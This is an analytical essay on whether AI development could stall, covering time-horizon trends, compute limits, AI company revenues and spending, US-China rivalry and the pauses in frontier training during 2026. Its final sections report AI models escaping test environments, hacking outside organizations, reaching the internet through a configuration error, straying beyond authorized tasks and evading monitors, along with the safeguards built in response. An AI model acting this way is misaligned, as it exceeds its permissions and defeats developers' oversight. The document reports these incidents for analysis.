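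METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. After an update, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. The newest measurements are also very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail.

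Extending the line compounds these uncertainties. The table gives the time from February 2026 until a model could handle tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 hours | 18 months | 35 months |

The answers run from five months to almost three years, and all of them assume that the trend continues.

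Ordinary benchmarks are worse for forecasting. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the top score on each new test, and tests hard enough to challenge the models of 2027 do not exist yet, so nobody can predict scores on them. Combined indexes such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoid this problem by putting results from many tests on one scale. The people who build the scale choose its spacing, as with IQ, so a ten-point gain at the bottom and a ten-point gain at the top may not be equal steps in ability.

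METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs involve other people and goals that change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that this difference matters a great deal. He compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is only four months of data from one company, and employees may give a model different tasks as it improves. But Naam's measure is closer to what customers pay for, and the gap between the forecasts and the data was widening.

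### Faster again in 2026

In November 2026, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, known as AI100, concluded that scaling was hitting limits (described in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Later that month, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it was not.

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

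The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The change in tokens probably cannot explain the drop, since it happened two years earlier. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to help from AI systems.

If the acceleration is real, Raschka is right that pretraining has not reached a ceiling, but the acceleration also weakens the argument that progress is predictable. Someone who had extended OpenAI's trend at the end of 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of seven within months. A scaling law predicts the loss that a given method will reach with a given amount of compute, but not when it will get there. The timing depends on how fast companies add compute and improve their methods.

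Anthropic's progress also sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's main finding that, on a version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the work. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

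### The cost of the next step

Ord's main objection to the trend lines is that the cost of running the best models is rising exponentially. He argues that for some models an hour of work already costs nearly as much as an hour of a person's time. If he is right, companies would be achieving longer time horizons through spending they could not sustain.

A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how fast the time horizon doubles with how fast the cost doubles. Suppose a model does a four-hour task for $40, and its successor does an eight-hour task. If the new task costs $80, the price is still $10 an hour and the trend can continue. If it costs $160, the price has doubled to $20 an hour, and after a few more such steps the model would cost more than a person. Redwood Research concludes in its title that most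 recent progress was probably affordable. Prices for a given ability also fall quickly, so a model that is too expensive when it appears may be cheap two years later. Ord's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a delay between an ability and its widespread use than to expect progress to end.

Text is a harder limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute would want about 32 times its text, or 44 trillion tokens, and the supply of good human writing does not grow to match. Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per weight, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run, and this uses up text faster. To get around the shortage, developers can have a large model write training material for a smaller one, as SemiAnalysis says Anthropic did, or use reinforcement learning, which produces new material whenever a model attempts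 a problem. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so mathematics and coding benefit most.

Electricity sets a limit that no training method can avoid. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 drew about 500 watts between them. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, projected that single AI companies would have one-gigawatt campuses by 2026, about two million times as much. Another increase of that size would take roughly a hundred times the energy the world uses. More efficient chips can stretch the supply, but the growth of the past 14 years cannot repeat. AI processors also need specialized fast memory, and three manufacturers make nearly all of it. New power plants and memory factories take years to build, so a shortage of either would slow the growth of compute long before it reached an absolute limit.

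The LessWrong post also suggests that part of the speed-up in time horizons could happen only once. Developers had been using far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase it very quickly until the two were equal. After that, both could grow only as fast as total compute. The post estimates that this moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The post predates the faster fall in loss that began in 2026, so it may explain the earlier speed-up but not the later one.

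Companies could also try to get further by running many copies of a model together. In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments with groups of agents and found that extra agents finished work sooner but helped less and less on harder problems. He concedes that there are few experiments so far. If he is right, a company with plenty of computers still has to pay for the next training run to get a better model.

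### Surprise and refusal

Scaling laws make it unlikely that funders will spend everything on a method before discovering that it doesn't work at all. The builders of expert systems had no curve relating the number of rules to performance, and DARPA spent years on its land vehicle before deciding that it would not work. A company planning a large training run can first do runs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute, which together cost about 11 percent as much. If the method is failing, the loss will probably stop falling in one of these smaller runs. Funders might still find the gains smaller than they had hoped, as they reportedly did in 2024.

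A funder can accept a scaling law's prediction and still decide that the improvement isn't worth the money. If one training run costs $10 billion and the next, on the same chips and with the same methods, costs $100 billion, the law predicts an 11 percent lower loss, but the funder has to guess what that reduction is worth. A program can lose its funding without failing, as when DARPA stopped funding speech recognition after Harpy had met its targets.

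Investors can also predict less than the argument assumes, because the curve forecasts a model's loss and they need to forecast income. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* notes that they have committed enormous sums to data centers and chips before anyone can reliably calculate the returns. Some of that investment depends on charts of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's graph for signs that the boom is fading, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the line rising. If the spending stopped, the line would flatten, and this would look like a technical limit to anyone who didn't know about the spending.

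Confidence can fall while the models are improving. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, his newsletter for late November 2026, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also mentioned a stock market fall steep enough for President Trump to step in. He gives few details of either, and a brief fall in share prices is much less serious than an AI winter.

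If companies stopped scaling because of cost, the near-term claim would fail, but the halt need not be permanent. The scaling laws are published, so anyone with cheaper chips could resume where the last company stopped. Researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s had no comparable trend to show a new sponsor.

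## Private money and product revenue since 2012

Neural-network researchers found new sponsors within months of AlexNet's win in 2012. Google reportedly paid $44 million for Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever's company, which had no product. It bought DeepMind a year later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. At the time, the technology companies were paying for research out of the profits of their other businesses. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought in paying customers on a large scale.

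Many people who doubt that another AI winter is possible point to those customers. They argue that a few officials, such as Flowers in Britain and Schwartz at DARPA, made the earlier cuts. Nobody has that much control over funding today, and companies that find AI useful would keep buying it even if some official lost interest. This argument assumes that customers pay for the research as well as the product. Their payments nearly cover both at Anthropic, but cover less than half of OpenAI's costs.

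### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent.

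OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish accounts. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The operating loss in the table comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays another press report.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
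|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | about $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |
| Basis | Company filing, unaudited | Press reports of an investor presentation |

The revenues are not strictly comparable. The Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's method should raise its revenue and costs by the same amount, so it doesn't explain the difference in losses.

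Some headlines put Anthropic's loss far higher, at $104 billion over nine months. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a loss even though the company spends nothing.

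AI companies often instead advertise their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Suppose a company earns $2.6 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.1 billion in September. Its revenue for the quarter is $10 billion, but its run rate at the end of September is 12 × 4.1, or about $49 billion. The company would earn that amount over the next year if its monthly revenue stayed at September's level.

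OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that its run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, the only figure for this period that a named executive has confirmed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, had reported a much higher figure that month from unnamed sources, which is hard to accept given Friar's statement unless the sources used a different measure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion.

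Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) said OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. They mostly blamed a weak response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had jumped in September after OpenAI released GPT-6, which users liked. If the sources are right, revenue depends on how a company's latest model compares with its rivals' and can stall within weeks of a disappointing release.

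Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. The company says it had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough for almost three years at that rate. But it has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or roughly $180 billion a year.

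### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing, more than any company before it. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), bought another $26 billion of shares privately (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They later fell below the offer price, then recovered to 45 percent above it in early December.

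Investors were less patient with OpenAI. It postponed its own listing until 2027 and cut both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, though the round still valued it at $1.25 trillion. Funders in late 2026 favored some AI companies over others, but they had not given up on AI.

Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. With the proceeds of the share sales, it would have about $237 billion. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, about 13 times its current yearly revenue, almost all of it on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175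 billion of expected payments outside that total. Only about $70 billion falls due within a year, so a cash shortage would come later, if revenue stopped growing.

### What the largest companies spend

Most of the data centers belong to other companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what the four largest spenders plan to put into capital spending (long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion, for a total of $720 to $740 billion. The four spent about $250 billion in 2024.

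At first glance the gap between this spending and AI revenue is enormous. In the third quarter the four companies spent about $210 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion, or one dollar for every eight. But a data center lasts for years, so a fairer comparison spreads its cost over its life. If the assets last six years on average, spending $730 billion in 2026 costs the companies:

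730 / 6 ≈ $122 billion a year

OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $108 billion a year (4 × $27 billion), almost enough to cover the yearly cost of one year's spending on assets. But the companies plan to keep building. If they spend $730 billion every year, then after six years they will be paying for six years' worth of assets at once, and the yearly cost will reach $730 billion. To match that, revenue would have to grow almost sevenfold, or about 38 percent a year for six years.

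That overstates the problem, because the same data centers also run search engines, advertising, office software and ordinary cloud storage. If half of the spending went to those uses, AI revenue would need to grow only 3.4 times, or about 23 percent a year. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. The calculation also omits some AI revenue, such as Google's income from its own models, and some costs, including electricity, staff and other companies' spending. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, plans to spend $90 to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year.

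Both companies have recently grown much faster than 23 or 38 percent a year, so the spending isn't obviously foolish. But it pays off only if growth continues for years, and OpenAI's two flat months show that it may not.

The four companies can no longer pay for everything out of their ordinary income. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on capital projects and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion.

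Their stock market value fell by about $900 billion in a day after they published these results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) argues that investors were comparing the cost of capital with the return on it for the first time since ChatGPT appeared. The same article reports that Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion for the quarter, and Amazon's had risen 39 percent to $46 billion. Some of that revenue comes from AI companies that pay with their investors' money, so it is weaker evidence of final demand than it looks.

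### Use and profit

Business use is the best evidence of demand for AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so it measures how widely AI has spread but gives little evidence of how much firms depend on it.

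Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them each brought in at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

It is less clear what companies gain from using AI. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Managers may be slow to notice gains, or competing companies may be passing them on to customers through lower prices. Still, that share should have risen if agents were quickly making companies more profitable.

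AI companies have sold the most in programming, and research on it shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. Companies that pay for code by the token may eventually ask why their spending rises so much faster than their output.

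Digital kept XCON because it could see the savings, while many other buyers of expert systems were experimenting. Anthropic's customers are past small experiments, but McKinsey's figures suggest that many companies cannot yet show savings like Digital's. Most of Anthropic's revenue also comes from customers who pay for what they use and can cut their use as quickly as they raised it.

### The bubble argument

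Official warnings go back at least to October 2025, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. The same day, the head of the International Monetary Fund compared valuations with those of the dot-com boom. People who ignored these warnings made money for at least a year, so the warnings were poor guides to timing. But they were about share prices, and a central bank can be right that shares are too expensive without knowing when they will fall.

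A more specific worry is that suppliers are funding their own customers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which plans to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from it. If both plans go ahead in full, Google will have supplied about a third of the money Anthropic pays it.

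Telephone equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s. Lucent lent heavily to young telephone companies so they could buy its equipment, and recorded the purchases as sales. When Winstar, one of the largest borrowers, went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost the loan and the customer.

Defenders of the AI deals can answer that Google and Amazon received shares instead of a promise of repayment, and that at the offer price each company's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic's paying customers also cover nearly all its present costs. This defense works for Anthropic's current purchases but is weaker for commitments worth 13 years of its revenue, because the shares would lose value just when Anthropic ran into trouble. OpenAI is more exposed because it depends more on investors. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, relays leaked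 accounts for 2025 in which almost half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its main shareholders.

Another reply is that even if there is a bubble, it may not matter much for the technology. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value in the late 1840s, but trains still run on many of the lines those investors paid for. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but the fiber-optic cable that such companies had laid later carried cheap internet traffic for others. On this view, investors could lose everything while AI development continued in the data centers they had paid for.

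The comparison with railways and fiber is only partly right. Railway embankments last for more than a century and buried fiber for decades, but an AI chip is usually out of date within about five years. If demand took ten years to recover, as it did for some of the fiber, most of today's chips would be worthless by then, though the buildings and their power connections would still be useful. A crash would therefore help AI researchers by making computing very cheap, but only for a few years.

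### Three ways it could end

People who say the AI bubble will burst may mean that some companies will fail, that funding for the whole field will fall, or that research will stop. These would have very different effects on frontier training (the training of the largest and most capable models).

The failure of a single company would probably slow AI development the least. If OpenAI ran out of money, a buyer would want its models and data center contracts, and competitors would hire its staff. Anthropic, Google and others would keep training models. Digital and IBM kept using expert systems after Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in the 1980s. But today's companies are much more closely tied together. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, some of it from OpenAI. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent on the day after the report of OpenAI's flat sales,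 although bad news about Nvidia also played a part. The failure of a large AI company could make lenders refuse to finance the others.

A general fall in funding would be much more serious for frontier training, depending on its size. If the four largest spenders halved their plans, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, well above the 2024 figure, and the stock of chips would keep growing, but more slowly. If they stopped buying altogether, companies could keep training at the present scale for several years, because the chips are so new. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending over their entire history at a little over $2 trillion, and they spent about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. But companies could not train a model with ten times the compute, so progress would depend on better methods, which might not arrive. This outcome would weaken the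 near-term claim most.

AI research as a whole is very unlikely to stop, because anyone can download capable models and a graduate student can test ideas on small ones. But these researchers could not afford frontier training, so the work that the near-term claim depends on could stall for decades while other AI research continued.

Product revenue protects existing models better than it protects the development of new ones. A trained model earns money whenever someone uses it, but a training run earns nothing until it is finished, so a company short of money can cut training and keep selling. Competition normally discourages this, because customers would leave for a rival with a better model, as OpenAI's experience in the autumn showed. If all the rivals ran short of money at once, that pressure would largely disappear.

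On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that commercial pressure would not rush Anthropic and that it would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force him to speed up or slow down. They can refuse to buy more shares, however, which matters to a company with such large commitments.

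### The 1980s and today

| | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Symbolics: $114 million in its best year | Anthropic: $17 billion in one quarter |
| Largest spending program | Strategic Computing: about $1 billion over ten years | Four technology companies: $720–740 billion in one year, including uses other than AI |
| Customers | A few with large savings, such as Digital, and many who were experimenting | More than 11,900 paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and about 100 million paying for ChatGPT |
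| Evidence of profit | Estimates by Digital and other users | 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey report some effect |
| Main payers | DARPA for research, companies and the military for machines | Four companies for most data centers, investors for about half of OpenAI's costs |

In its best year, Symbolics took in about $340 million in today's dollars, and Anthropic takes in that much in two days. AI revenue of this size seems very unlikely to shrink to nothing, even if growth stops, because millions of people already use the products at work, far more than ever used expert systems.

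Despite its scale, AI funding still depends on a few payers, and in this respect the two periods are more alike. If Amazon and Alphabet alone halved their capital spending, the total for the four companies would fall by almost 30 percent. Unlike DARPA, the four have large profits of their own and compete with one another, and none of them cut its plans because its shares fell. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. But the companies now need outside money to keep building, and they raise it from the same investors. If those investors lost patience, all four might have to cut spending at about the same time.

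## Rivalry between states, many funders and the pauses of 2026

If American investors stopped funding AI, Chinese companies could carry on without them. People who think AI can no longer collapse often make this argument, as do defenders of the no-control claim. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and several companies in each country are competing to build the best models. On this view, no single decision could end the work, because whoever stopped would be letting a rival take the lead.

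The argument assumes that AI has many funders and that they decide independently. AI has more funders now than when one British council could end the country's main robotics project, but their independence is more doubtful.

### How independent the funders are

Suppose that five funders each have a 20 percent chance of pulling out of AI over the next few years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five pull out is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose that half of each funder's risk comes from a single event, such as a financial crisis, that would drive out all five. That event has a 10 percent chance, so the chance of losing all five is at least 1 in 10, even though each funder's own risk is still 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why adding more funders of the same kind gives little protection against a shared shock.

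A single shock could hit many American AI companies at once because they share suppliers and investors. Most of them buy chips from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A war over Taiwan would therefore hit every American developer. The companies also raise money from many of the same investors, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic while competing with it.

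The companies also train similar networks in similar ways, so they tend to run into the same problems. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If the shared method stopped improving, they would probably all find out at about the same time.

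Chinese developers are more independent, since they have different investors and a government that wants them to succeed. They are also not far behind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its best open-weight model scored 46.3 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Nobody could withdraw these models if the leading companies shut down, so a halt in America would set AI capabilities back by perhaps a year.

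Followers would find it harder to keep up the pace after catching up. A lag of 6 to 12 months measures how quickly they reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible. The leader also has to pay for the experiments that fail, so a follower that took the lead might slow down.

### What the two governments say

The American and Chinese governments both want to win the AI race. At a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI. He said that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Xi has called for more international cooperation, promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries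 build their own AI abilities. Promoting open-source AI suits a country that is slightly behind, because free models can attract users whom the leader would charge.

The United States also tries to slow China down. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the restrictions would continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips as one of the countries' main unresolved disputes.

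American officials who say that nobody can hold AI back also restrict chip exports to China in the belief that this will delay Chinese AI. If the restrictions do delay it, a government can influence how fast AI develops, at least in another country.

The two governments have also begun to cooperate. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

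Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Bessent ruled out autonomous AI for major military actions, and that China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to "remain under human control".

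None of these commitments limits how capable a model either country may train, so a government could keep all of them and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The military rule would also be hard to check, since a government could easily change a system that recommends targets into one that attacks them.

The official record therefore suggests that if one country stopped, the other would probably continue. But rivalry may not keep both going if the results disappoint. In the 1980s, DARPA cut its AI research while Japan was still increasing its spending.

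### What companies halted in 2026

The companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026, although none of them was short of money.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run started on August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Anthropic added automatic blocking of escape attempts |
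| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on October 1 |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not resumed by early December | Customers got GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

OpenAI explained the summer halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its own rules call critical. Immediately after the attack, it stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each job before letting it restart. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued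 while the largest one waited. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

To restart, OpenAI began monitoring the models' internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, then to staff, who are expected to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. This monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, but OpenAI still began releasing Astra on September 3.

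Anthropic's summer pause came after it disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations. The company built a system that scans a model's actions during a task and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, according to Fortune (September 2026).

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

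OpenAI alone decided to resume training, and outsiders had only partly checked its defenses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

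In internal tests, the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI gave up an October release while it was trying to raise its revenue, and the successor it sold instead disappointed customers. This was probably the most costly of OpenAI's halts, although it applied to one version of a product and research could continue.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident had caused it. Amodei said the company had decided to require better security and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) before building its next generation of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.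 Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

Amodei thinks American companies lead China by 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that. Four such delays would use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. An American competitor two or three months behind the delayed company could catch up after two delays.

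### The argument over pacing

In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was proposing one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI systems had started to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

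He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models do both, and he thinks one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. His argument is a reply to the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause, but it assumes that methods developed on today's models will work on more capable ones.

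Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. The evaluators matter most to the question of control, because a company that slows down needs more than its rivals' public statements to know that they have done the same. Evaluators could provide that evidence, but only about companies that let them in. Amodei admits that verifying an agreement with authoritarian governments would be difficult.

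Trump rejected a slowdown after the September summit, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He objects that China would benefit, and Amodei's own estimate of the American lead gives this objection some force. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but Zuckerberg's argument does not cover less careful companies that choose not to delay.

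On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord has no legal force and does not limit the speed of development, so Trump could sign it without changing his position.

Amodei (2026) went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, but he now wants Congress to make the slowdown compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposal would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the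 next one, except for safety work. He would ban companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had improved to match, but he does not specify the levels.

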